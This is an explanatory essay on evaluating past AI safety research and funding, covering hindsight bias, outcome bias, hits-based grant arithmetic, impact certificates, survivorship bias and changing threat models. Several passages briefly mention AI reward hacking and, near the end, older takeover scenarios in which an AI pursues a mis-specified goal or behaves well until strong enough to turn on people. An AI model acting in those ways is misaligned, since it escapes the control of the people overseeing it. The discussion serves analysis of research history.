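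The formula makes it harder to say how much of the shift in Fischhoff's war example was a mistake. Students who read no ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, and those who read that the British won gave them 57.2%. That rise would be justified for a student who found two readings of the passage equally plausible, one implying a chance of about 6% and the other about 62%. This is a lot of uncertainty, but the passage was short and the war unfamiliar. The students also couldn't have known that most of the endings were false, so some may have reasoned well from bad information.

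The four figures in the right-hand column of the table add up to about 171%, although each student's own estimates had to add up to 100%. Sound reasoning can also produce a total above 100% when different people receive different reports, so the total does not by itself prove error. In the worked example, the evaluator started with a 60% figure for reward hacking *not* becoming common. If she had learned that it had not, she should have raised this figure to about 67%. Added to the 50% for the opposite report, that makes 117%.

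One objection to Hedden is that a perfectly rational person would know exactly how strongly any evidence supports a claim, so outcomes could teach her nothing about that. He doubts this, and adds that people who fall short of the ideal should still adjust for their uncertainty. But he accepts that people can shift their views too far, or for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as protecting their self-esteem. *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias* (Gerken, 2024) examines Hedden's criticism of the psychological research.

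Some experiments show shifts in judgment that the outcome can't justify. Roese and Vohs describe studies in which people had to explain how an event could have turned out differently. People who had to give two explanations showed less hindsight bias than people who had to give ten, although both groups knew the same outcome. This was apparently because ten were hard to find and the difficulty made the alternatives seem implausible. The effect vanished when researchers led people to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

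*Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, an online essay, raises a different objection, which concerns people's own past opinions. It argues that someone who is unsure what they used to think, and who trusts their own judgment, should raise their estimate of how strongly they expected an event once it happens. One reader replied that later events can't change the probability a person assigned at an earlier date. But the essay is about estimating that probability, and its argument holds when nobody wrote the number down. If the grant-maker has an email recording her 2016 probability as 30%, she has nothing left to estimate, and any higher figure is false.

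### A critic who changed his mind

In 2026 Dylan Matthews, a former journalist who works for Coefficient Giving, published an essay about a mistake he thinks he made in 2015. That year he attended a conference of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Risks from AI dominated the discussions. Matthews wrote in Vox that he feared speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could do a great deal for the world's poorest people. He now considers it extremely obvious that he was wrong.

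Matthews treats as vindicated the claims that AI could prove hugely important and that it would probably improve quickly. He leaves open how dangerous AI is and where it should rank among other causes, and notes that the people he credits disagree about both. His essay therefore supports a premise behind many judgments about which research was relevant, but little more. Someone could have foreseen the rise of AI and still backed research that did nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Matthews does say that people he met in 2015 went on to do very influential work, but work can influence the field without reducing risk.

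If he now misremembered himself as having been open to the importance of AI, his published Vox article would show the mistake. The article is less useful for checking his reasons. He says one was a bias against anything that sounded like futurism, but he isn't sure he could have put it into words at the time, so part of his explanation is a reconstruction made eleven years later.

He also offers some evidence that the outcome was neither inevitable nor easy to foresee. In the summer of 2015, nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI did not exist. Even most computer scientists failed to anticipate how well deep learning would work, so the evidence they shared can't have made the result obvious.

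Matthews's conclusion that he was wrong to dismiss the possibility is about how well he reasoned in 2015, and AI's later progress is only indirect evidence of that. Hedden's second reason applies here. The case for taking advanced AI seriously relied on abstract argument and extrapolation, which Matthews thought unreliable. Their success here is evidence that the argument was stronger than he had believed, so he is right to revise his opinion of it upwards. But suppose he had thought it equally likely that the 2015 arguments supported a 20% or a 60% chance of what followed. He should now estimate that they supported a 50% chance, and an estimate of 40% in 2015 would not have been foolish.

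Matthews also says that he now trusts the people who predicted transformative AI much more than he did. They all expected the same development, so the rise of AI is weaker evidence of their good judgment than a series of correct, unrelated forecasts would be. He supports his case with predictions for 2025 that two members of this community, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, made at the end of 2024. He calls these very accurate, apart from a large underestimate of AI companies' revenue. Because Cotra and Wildeford made the predictions in advance, he can judge their accuracy without reconstructing what the two believed.

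Hindsight bias may have made Matthews too hard on himself. Fischhoff warned that decision-makers who look back on a surprise can wrongly conclude that the warning signs were clear and blame themselves for ignoring them. But Matthews also has an interest in crediting AI safety work, since his employer funds it.

### What reduces the bias

Telling people about hindsight bias doesn't seem to eliminate it. *I knew it all along* describes a 1977 study by Fischhoff in which participants who learned about the bias and were told to avoid it still showed it.

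Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias either. Roese and Vohs compare two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found less hindsight bias among experts. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) used more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, and found no relation between expertise and the bias. A panel of experienced AI researchers could therefore be as prone to it as anyone else.

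A better-supported method is to consider the opposite, which means explaining how events could have turned out otherwise. In a 1988 study by Arkes and colleagues, physicians read about a patient's symptoms and several possible diagnoses, and then learned which diagnosis was correct. Those who had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. Roese and Vohs report similar benefits in accounting, law and political analysis. They recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives, because struggling to think of more can backfire.

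An evaluator of the 2016 judgments could use this method to ask how reward hacking might have stayed rare. Developers might have kept training models mainly to imitate human text, with little use of rewards, or found a way to write scoring code that models could not exploit. If either possibility looked realistic in 2016, the current frequency of reward hacking was less predictable than it now seems.

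Hedden thinks such methods may be a step in the wrong direction, because they could remove a justified shift along with the excess. The evaluator in the worked example would make this mistake if she considered the opposite and went back to 40%. To avoid it, she can write down the range of probabilities she thinks the evidence could have supported and calculate the justified figure before she corrects for anything.

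Forecasts recorded in advance remove the need for most of this reconstruction. Before a safety project begins, a funder can ask several researchers how likely they think each possible result is. If someone later says that the findings were obvious, the funder can check what the researchers expected. Fischhoff and Beyth could detect the errors in people's memories only because they had the original forecasts. Their work shows that a record can expose memory distortion, but not that seeing the record stops people from viewing the outcome as inevitable.

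Supporters of preregistration have argued that it protects researchers from hindsight bias about their own results by making them state their research questions and analysis plans beforehand. In *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) tested this claim on 351 scientists presenting conference posters. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that they found practically no correlation (−0.01) between preregistering a study and how expected its results seemed to the scientists afterwards. Blank and colleagues suspect that psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. But an analysis plan need not state how probable each result is, so the study is only weak evidence about numerical forecasts.

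Someone evaluating research priorities from 2016 cannot collect new forecasts from that year, so they have to work from documents. Meuer (2022) found that texts written after an event, including Wikipedia articles, can make it look more foreseeable and inevitable than it was, and suggested that research reports and written expert opinions may be especially prone to this. Documents written in 2016 are safer, but many contain no probabilities.

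## Outcome bias: judging a decision by how it turned out

A written forecast stops an evaluator from misremembering the odds, but she can still judge the decision by its result. Suppose a grant-maker wrote in a 2016 memo that a project had a 10% chance of success, and explained why success would be valuable enough to justify the cost. The evaluator reads the memo and agrees that 10% was the right figure, but still rates the grant lower because the project failed.

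This is outcome bias, which means giving a decision's result more weight than it deserves as evidence of the decision's quality. It changes the evaluator's grade even when she has the odds right, whereas hindsight bias would have changed her estimate of the odds.

### Surgery, roulette and playing cards

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated the effect by telling people the odds. In the first of five experiments, 20 students read about medical decisions. In one case, a heart condition had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Each student rated this decision twice, at widely separated points in the questionnaire, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one version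 the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died.

Students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70 points. Many students said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the design probably understated the effect.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count in judging a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

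A reader of the medical cases might suspect that the physician knew something that wasn't in the story. Another experiment therefore used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, and its 40 participants were told that the person choosing knew no more than they did. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30.

| Decision | Average rating if it turned out well | Average rating if it turned out badly |
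|---|---|---|
| He takes the gamble | 7.5 (he wins $300) | −6.5 (he wins nothing) |
| He takes the $200 | 15.1 (the gamble would have lost) | 9.3 (the gamble would have won) |

The bottom row shows that people also rated the man lower for missing a win. People may judge a funder the same way if it rejects a project that then succeeds with someone else's backing.

The last experiment tested whom people would trust with later decisions. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks for them both, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had few red ones, but staying would have been better after a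 red card. So a classmate who lost the first draw made a better second choice than one who won it.

But the students tended to trust the classmate more after wins and less after losses. Of the 29 who read that the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate decide for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. A funder that picks its advisers by their results could make the same mistake.

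One explanation for outcome bias is that a result draws people's attention to the arguments it seems to confirm. After a patient dies, for example, the risk of death seems a stronger objection to the surgery. Baron and Hershey found this pattern when a physician had chosen the surgery but not when the patient had, so this explanation accounts for only part of the bias.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online. Each person read only one ending, so nobody could compare the two or copy an earlier answer. They rated the decision 1.78 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. In standard deviations, the gap was 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. The team estimated the same gaps in the original heart case at 0.53 and 0.21, but the comparison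 is rough because the designs differ. Neither study had a group that read no ending, so we can't tell how much success raised the ratings and how much failure lowered them.

Most participants in the replication thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 of 705 said that people should definitely or probably ignore them, and even those 44 rated the successful decision 0.75 points higher. The others were following a standard they believed in. Whether they made a mistake depends on whether they could have learned anything about the decision from its result.

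### When a result is fair evidence

The result of a decision is often evidence of how good the decision was. In Baron and Hershey's example, an outsider who knows only that a space shuttle was lost has reason to suspect a bad decision, because the accident, like Hedden's derailment, is evidence about things that insiders knew. But an evaluator who already knows everything the decision-maker knew, including the odds, learns nothing more from the result about how good the decision was. The participants in the roulette experiment were in this position.

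A result can also improve the next decision without showing whether the last one was good. A card drawn from the mystery deck is evidence about the mix of cards in it, but not about whether drawing from that deck was wise.

In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) criticised research in this area for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of a logical fallacy, affirming the consequent. The ordinary version of the fallacy concludes that a decision was bad because bad decisions have bad results and this result was bad. This doesn't follow, since good decisions can have bad results too. But if bad results are more common after bad decisions, a bad result does make it more probable that the decision was bad. The likelihood ratio gives the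 size of the change, which may be very small.

The weight a result deserves therefore depends on how much the evaluator can find out about the decision itself. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing, because the case for a good grant may depend on diffuse information that is hard to summarise. Outsiders who can't see that information have some reason to look at results instead, and much more reason than staff who can read the internal write-ups.

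An evaluator also needs to know what the decision-maker could choose from. In *Blaming the Strawless Brickmaker*, Li and Hsee argue that a fair judgment of someone who selects people or papers must consider their constraints as well as their results. Suppose 1% of the applications one funder receives would succeed, and 5% of those it picks do. A second funder's grants succeed 10% of the time, but 10% of all the applications it receives would succeed. The first funder has chosen far better than the second.

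Outcome bias is a mistake in judging how good a decision was, which is a separate question from how much blame someone deserves. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced the term "moral luck" in 1976 for cases in which people's moral standing seems to depend on things they can't control. In one of Nagel's examples, a drunk driver swerves onto the pavement, and we blame him far more if someone is standing there. A person can think the extra blame is deserved and still agree that driving drunk was an equally bad decision either way. Williams went further and imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art, a choice that only success could justify. A funder deciding whom to trust with its next grant doesn't have to settle this debate, because it needs to know how well people choose.

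### What twenty failed grants can show

Karnofsky calls Open Philanthropy's approach "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes, as venture capitalists do. He compares two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He regards them as equally promising because the expected number of deaths prevented is 500 for each. He says Open Philanthropy is willing to fund work that is more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value is high enough.

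Even when a funder of this kind chooses well, the project usually fails. Suppose a good selector of risky projects picks a winner 10% of the time and a poor selector 5% of the time, and each grant succeeds or fails independently. Suppose also that an evaluator starts out 50% confident that a particular selector is good.

| Record | Probability for a good selector | Probability for a poor selector | Likelihood ratio | Credence that the selector is good |
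|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grant, no winner | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.06 for poor | 49% |
| 1 grant, 1 winner | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 for good | 67% |
| 20 grants, no winner | 0.12 | 0.36 | 2.9 for poor | 25% |
| 20 grants, 1 winner | 0.27 | 0.38 | 1.4 for poor | 42% |
| 20 grants, 2 winners | 0.29 | 0.19 | 1.5 for good | 60% |

An evaluator learns almost nothing from a single failed grant. Twenty failures in a row are moderate evidence against the selector, but a board that dismissed everyone with that record would lose 12% of its good selectors and keep 64% of its poor ones. Over twenty grants, a single lucky one can change which way the evidence points by raising the number of winners from one to two.

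To tell good selectors from poor ones reliably, a funder needs many more grants. Suppose it will accept a 5% chance of calling a poor selector good, and wants an 80% chance of recognising a good one. A standard approximation gives the number of grants:

*n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 150*

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% chance that a poor selector passes the test and an 80% chance that a good one does. Over 150 grants, a poor selector would average 7.5 winners and a good one 15, and the dividing line falls at about 12. A selector who makes ten grants a year would need 15 years to reach 150.

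This calculation assumes that everyone can recognise a winner, but in AI safety they can't, because there is no ground truth to check against. Suppose evaluators recognise 80% of the real winners and mistake 5% of the other projects for winners. A good selector will then appear to succeed 12.5% of the time and a poor one 8.75%. This narrower gap raises the number of grants needed to about 390. The number rises further if many of the grants depend on the same threat model, since they would tend to succeed or fail together.

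So a single wasted grant or famous success shows little about a funder's judgment. Karnofsky's historical examples have the same limitation. He cites the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation. This is a good reason to think that philanthropy can produce very large successes, but it is weak evidence that the foundation was good at choosing projects.

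A hits-based funder that chooses grants poorly can also use this arithmetic to explain away years of failures as the expected result of aiming high. An evaluator who wants an answer sooner has to examine how the funder made its decisions. Karnofsky writes in his essay that a funder should consider how important, neglected and tractable a problem is, estimate the best and worst plausible results, and look for the strongest counterarguments. An evaluator with access to the internal write-ups can check whether staff did this for a particular grant, regardless of how the project turned out.

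### Paying for results after the fact

Some funders have tried to use outcomes by paying for good work after it is finished, which is called retroactive funding. Its simplest form is a prize. *Impact Markets*, an essay on how such schemes could work, points out that prizes alone don't help people who need money to start. It suggests that, at best, prizes encourage a few people to do cheap things they might have done anyway.

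Impact certificates are meant to solve that problem. A charity funds a project by selling investors a certificate for it. If the project turns out well, a foundation buys the certificate for a price that reflects the good the project did, and the investors keep the profit. The foundation no longer has to predict which projects will succeed. A team building such a market argued in 2022 that a funder who expects 10% of its grants to succeed could cut its work to a tenth, while investors with local knowledge looked for promising projects.

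A foundation can offer a prize for a good outcome as an incentive without claiming that the winner made a wise decision, so paying by outcome is not in itself outcome bias. But it can encourage unwise decisions. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, an online post from 2022, argues that investors profit when a project does good but lose no more when it does harm than when it has no effect, since a certificate for the project is worth nothing in either case.

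A project with a 45% chance of doing $1 million worth of good and a 55% chance of doing $1 million worth of harm has an expected loss of $100,000, so nobody should start it. But if foundations pay in full for good results, the project's certificate has an expected payout of $450,000, and investors could profitably fund the project at any cost below that. Sceptics couldn't push the price down by betting against the certificate, because $450,000 is the correct estimate of its average payout.

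The post's particular concern is work on risks to humanity's survival, where a well-meant project can spread dangerous information or intensify competition among AI laboratories. A contributor to the online discussion *being an individual alignment grantmaker* raised a related worry that markets of this kind might speed up AI more than they make it safer, because they reward knowledge and software that anyone can use, and much AI progress consists of these.

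One proposed remedy is to cap the payment at the project's ex ante expected value. The project in the example had an ex ante value of minus $100,000, so a foundation would pay nothing for it even if it ended well.

In its simplest form, this cap would also discourage good projects that are likely to fail. A project with a 10% chance of doing $1 million worth of good and no chance of doing harm has an ex ante value of $100,000. Under the cap, investors would receive $100,000 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, or $10,000 on average. If the project cost $20,000, they would refuse to fund it, although its expected value to society is five times its cost. A foundation could avoid this by paying the full value of a success whenever the project had been worth starting, and nothing otherwise.

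Either rule requires someone to estimate the ex ante value after the project has succeeded, and hindsight bias can inflate that estimate, as the post points out. An increase of ten percentage points, slightly less than the average in Fischhoff's experiments, would raise the harmful project's estimated chance of success from 45% to 55% and turn its expected loss of $100,000 into an expected gain of $100,000. Errors in the other direction wouldn't balance this, because nobody asks a foundation to buy the certificates of projects that did harm. Investors who expect the foundation to overestimate a project's value will pay more for its certificates in advance.

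Even an unbiased evaluator could approve the harmful project. Suppose she thinks the original evidence supported either a 20% or a 70% chance of success and finds both readings equally plausible, so her estimate averages 45%. If the project succeeds, the adjustment that Hedden defends raises her estimate to 59%, which implies that the project had an expected value of about $180,000 when it began. Her reasoning is sound, but investors can count on her judging projects more favourably than she would have at the start, because she is only asked about those that succeeded.

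The cap also works only if every buyer respects it. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* notes that a certificate's price depends on the most any future buyer will pay. A careful foundation that refuses to buy therefore does little to lower the price if a careless one will buy.

Readers of the post suggested making investors pay for harm. One proposed requiring a deposit that the foundation could destroy if the project turned out badly. Another relayed the idea of compulsory insurance. The insurer would pay for any harm, as later assessed by a trusted board, and so would charge more upfront for dangerous projects. Both ideas could work for moderate harms, but no deposit or insurer could cover a catastrophe, so investors would still not bear its full cost.

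The team building the market replied that it had spent most of June 2021 to March 2022 thinking about the risks. It also said that prizes had long existed and that nobody could stop a rich person from rewarding whatever they liked. This is a fair point, but a market with investors would attract far more money to a risky project than the occasional prize does. The critics wanted funders to pay for work on the market itself only in advance, because otherwise its founders, too, could expect a reward if it did good and no penalty if it did harm.

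A foundation could have independent judges record an estimate of the ex ante value when the certificate first goes on sale, so that nobody has to reconstruct it later. But someone would then have to assess every project before it began. One reader raised this objection to basing deposits on expected harm, because impact certificates were supposed to leave such forecasts to investors.

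## Survivorship: which research lines are left to be judged

Survivorship bias affects which decisions an evaluator gets to judge, whereas hindsight bias and outcome bias distort the judgment itself. It means drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted without counting the ones that vanished. Matthews, for instance, can't recall everyone he met at the 2015 conference, and the people he does name all became influential.

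### Abraham Wald's missing aircraft

The best-known illustration is Abraham Wald's work during the Second World War. In 1943 Wald, a statistician in a research group at Columbia University, wrote a series of memoranda on how to estimate the vulnerability of aircraft from the damage on those that returned. In one worked example, 380 of 400 planes return. Of the original 400, 80% return without a hit, 8% with one hit, 5% with two, 1% with three, 0.5% with four and 0.5% with five.

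Let *q* be the chance that a plane survives any one hit. The planes that returned with one hit are a fraction *q* of all those that took one hit, so 0.08 ÷ *q* of the fleet must have taken one. The same reasoning gives 0.05 ÷ *q*² for two hits, and so on. If enemy fire caused all the losses, these shares and the 80% without a hit must add up to the whole fleet:

*0.80 + 0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 1*

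The solution is about 0.85, so each hit had roughly a 15% chance of bringing a plane down. Someone who inspected the 60 damaged planes on the airfield would have seen none of the hits that brought planes down.

Wald also considered hits on different parts of a plane. If shots land evenly over planes in the air, but the returning ones have few holes in their engines, then planes with engine damage mostly didn't return, and the engines need armour. Wald's memoranda don't record the exchange in the popular version of the story, where officers want to armour the parts with the most holes until he corrects them. That exchange seems to come from colleagues' later recollections.

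Wald could make his estimate because he knew how many planes had set out, but nobody has a similar count for AI safety research. Abandoned programmes are harder to find than lasting ones because they lack the staff, citations and authors to record their history. Suppose funders backed 40 lines of research in 2016 and eight of them, or 20%, proved useful. If an evaluator ten years later finds six of the useful lines but only nine of the other 32, she will put the success rate at 40% (six of 15), twice the true figure.

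### Four ways to drop out of the record

Failed projects often go unrecorded because nobody has much reason to write them up, and this makes a field's success rate look too high. *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo's 2026 history of the field, mentions two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. Neither "went very far". The remark is in a footnote and gives no names or reasons, so a reader can't tell whether the ideas were bad or the company gave them too little time.

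Some researchers choose not to publish their work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute made its research private by default because it worried that publishing would speed up dangerous AI. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether most of that work succeeded or failed.

The private documents that people later learn about are also a biased sample. Around 2018 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote a long internal document arguing that AI would keep improving mainly through more computing power. He never released it, but people still mention it because the idea did well and he became famous. They are less likely to mention equally confident memos from 2018 that turned out wrong. Even Amodei was only partly right, since according to *What just happened?* he expected human-level AI to exist by now.

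Successes can also go uncounted when developers absorb them into ordinary engineering and stop calling them safety research. In 2021 OpenAI was working on WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web. Ngo, who joined the company that year, recalls a colleague arguing that it was a safety project because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined the project. ChatGPT, which someone from the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", was then built with much of WebGPT's code.

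An evaluator who searches for work labelled "safety" today would probably miss ChatGPT. They could therefore overlook a success, since the techniques behind ChatGPT made models follow instructions better. They could also overlook a harm, as Ngo regards the launch of ChatGPT as one of the events that most accelerated AI.

Decisions to hold back leave even less trace. In a comment on Ngo's history, one researcher, apparently Jan Kulveit, wrote that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". Other commenters call the writer Jan, and he describes as an insider the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague, where Kulveit works.

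His example is an early 2023 retreat where ACS members discussed why language models were poor at acting on their own and what would help, such as space to write out their thoughts and "harnesses", the software that connects a model to tools. They thought these ideas were easy ways to make AI more capable, so they published nothing about them and went on with theoretical work. Kulveit thinks that if ACS had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and more famous. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and raising money, although he says its funding has improved since 2026.

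This is one insider's account, and other things could explain the group's difficulties. It is also unclear how much the group achieved by staying silent. Both ideas became standard in the industry anyway, and one commenter guessed that having an idea is a small part of making AI more capable. But if ACS did delay anything, a list of its publications wouldn't show the delay.

Crediting restraint is difficult because, as another commenter pointed out, anyone can claim not to have done something. A reader proposed that researchers post a hash of each dangerous idea. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and posting it lets the writer prove later that the text existed by that date without revealing it beforehand. Someone who had considered doing this replied that showing you had a good version of an idea takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, which isn't worth the effort for something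 you don't intend to build. Hashes would also create a survivorship problem, because a researcher could post 100 of them and reveal only the three that came true. Evaluators would need to know how many each person had posted.

Another suggestion was to deduct credit for harmful work instead of awarding it for restraint. This is more practical, since harmful work usually leaves evidence, but it requires an estimate of the harm. It would also give ACS a zero for its silence, the same score as a group that never had the ideas.

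### How the choice of group changes a track record

Survivorship affects the records of groups of people as well as research lines. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom wrote about the dangers of superhuman AI long before most computer scientists took the subject seriously, so considered alone they look prescient. Both were prominent among the Extropians, an online circle of the 1990s that combined libertarian politics with the hope that technology would overcome human limits such as ageing. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) introduced two studies of this group. Tabarrok read its archived discussions and was repeatedly surprised by how much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk its members had already covered in 1996.

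His other study is less flattering. It covers predictions that Eric Drexler, Nick Szabo and five other Extropians made in 1995 about when technologies would arrive, including indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids. Drexler, a pioneer of ideas about nanotechnology, did worst. He predicted that by 2026 people would be able to build things with molecular assemblers, revive the cryonically frozen and upload minds to computers, and that a substantial part of the economy would be outside the solar system, none of which has happened.

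Imagine 100 futurists who each bet on one technology. Five choose AI, which succeeds, and the other 95 choose technologies that fail. Someone who starts from AI's success and looks for people who predicted it will find five futurists with perfect records, even though only 5% of the 100 were right, a rate that may be no better than luck.

Scoring a wider group isn't always fairer, though. Tabarrok counted the dates that seven people gave for a range of technologies rather than scoring warnings about AI, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom aren't responsible for Drexler's forecasts. The study is better evidence about the long-range speculation popular in the circle than about any other member's judgment. A funder deciding whether to trust Bostrom should score everything he predicted, while one deciding whether to trust the style of reasoning should score everyone who used it, including those whose technologies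 never arrived.

Other evaluators have tried not to select forecasters for their successes. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky scored the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because he remembered that people call them the "Big Three". The programmer Dan Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, keeping those whose predictions were old enough to check. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7%, and *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarises his verdict on futurists as "quite bad".

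Both methods stop an evaluator from choosing cases because they succeeded, but they still select for fame. Karnofsky's writers were famous for entertaining fiction, whereas a futurist may become famous for bold forecasts, which are less likely to come true. Karnofsky also thought his comparison was in many ways unfair to present AI forecasts, because he considered the old predictions much less careful.

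### Papers that wake up late

Even a complete list of research lines can mislead someone who scores it too early. In bibliometrics, a "sleeping beauty" is a paper that attracts little notice for years and then suddenly becomes important. In *Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Anthony van Raan (2004) measured how long such papers went largely unnoticed and how many citations they received each year before and after that changed. He found that few papers went almost uncited for a long time and then became highly cited. His most extreme case was a 1986 physics paper on supergravity that was largely ignored for about ten years, until string theorists found a use for it.

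Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, objected that earlier counts relied on arbitrary thresholds for what counts as a sleep. They proposed a "beauty coefficient" that needs none:

1. Plot a paper's citations for each year, and draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations.
2. For each year up to the peak, subtract the actual citations from the height of the line.
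3. Divide each result by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none, and add up the answers.

A paper whose citations climb steadily scores zero. A paper scores 81 if it has no citations in the year it appears, one a year for the next nine years and 20 in the tenth. A straight line from the first year to the peak rises by two citations a year, so the paper falls below the line by 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 17, and these gaps add up to 81. But someone who calculated the score after five years would have got about zero, because the peak had not happened yet. At that point, the paper's citations looked the same as those of a paper that would stay obscure.

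Ke and colleagues applied the measure to 22 million papers from more than a century. They found a continuous range of delays, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. For example, citations of the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics rose sharply only in the 1990s. Many papers became important outside the discipline they appeared in, so a study confined to the original field could miss their success. Citation studies also can't count valuable papers that nobody has rediscovered yet.

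Citations only measure attention, but the delays show why a line of AI safety research that looks useless after five years may still prove useful. Suppose 10% of research lines eventually prove useful, and that 40% of those lines and 90% of the rest look useless after five years. A line that looks useless at that point then has about a 5% chance of proving useful. That is half its initial chance, so a funder may reasonably stop paying for it. But if the funder also records every such line as a failure, it will misclassify 40% of the lines that eventually prove useful.

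Recording these lines as unresolved is more accurate. Researchers can keep that label from becoming a permanent excuse by saying at the start what they expect to see and by when.

### A list fixed from documents of the time

Wald could correct for survivorship bias because he knew how many planes had set out. An evaluator of research needs a similar starting point, called a sampling frame, which is the complete list of cases from which she chooses those to score. She can build one from documents of the time, and she should fix it before she looks at how any of the cases turned out. In 2015, for example, the Future of Life Institute announced grants to 37 research teams chosen from nearly 300 applications. Someone who scored all 37 would have to include the projects that are now forgotten. With access to the rejected applications, she could also check whether the institute had turned down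 better projects than those it funded. The 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 guide could serve as a frame for a future evaluator.

The choice of documents can also introduce survivorship bias. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is an obvious starting point for a study of 2016 because people still cite it, so a list of research lines drawn from it alone would favour ideas that lasted. The evaluator would do better to include every research agenda and grant list she can find from that year, even obscure ones. She should also track each line by its content, since developers may have adopted it under another name.

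A frame shows which research lines are missing, but not whether they were useful. In the earlier example, the evaluator found 15 of 40 research lines, six of them useful. If she knows that there were 40, the success rate could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the missing 25 was useful, to 78%, if all of them were. If she then traces 15 more and finds that one was useful, the range narrows to between 18% and 43%. This range is less precise than the 40% she would have reported without a frame, but it contains the true figure of 20%.

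Ideas that nobody wrote down will be missing from any such list. Tabarrok could study what the Extropians thought about AI in 1996 because their discussions survived in an archive. The ideas that ACS discussed at its retreat became public only because a member mentioned them in an online comment three years later, and by then the industry had already adopted them.

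## Changing threat models: which danger a past judgment is scored against

An evaluator with a complete list of research lines from 2016 still has to decide which danger to score them against, because researchers' expectations of how an AI catastrophe would happen have changed a great deal since then.

### From written goals to trained models

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on AI's threat to human survival, dates the start of formal research to the 2000s. Many researchers then pictured programmers writing a goal into a program that could improve itself. The program would soon become far more capable than any person, and it would pursue the goal exactly as written, including any mistakes in it.

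Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrated this worry in a 2017 talk with a scene from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse tells a magical broom to fill a cauldron, and it follows the order so literally that it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, as Matthew Barnett (2023) reports in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*.

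The speed of improvement mattered as much as the faulty goal. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, finds both ideas in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which assumes that AI will probably become superintelligent through a sudden jump in ability. According to Adamczewski, several of Bostrom's conclusions depend on that jump, including the claims that a single system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that people could not solve the problem by trial and error, and that an AI would probably behave well until it was strong enough to turn on them.

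By 2019 the researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They argued that humanity could lose control of its future even if AI improved gradually, as long as its aims differed from ours. Others proposed risks that did not depend on an AI's aims. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, a July 2020 interview (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), covered both the older "brain in a box" scenario, where one very capable system appears suddenly, and the implications of smoother progress.

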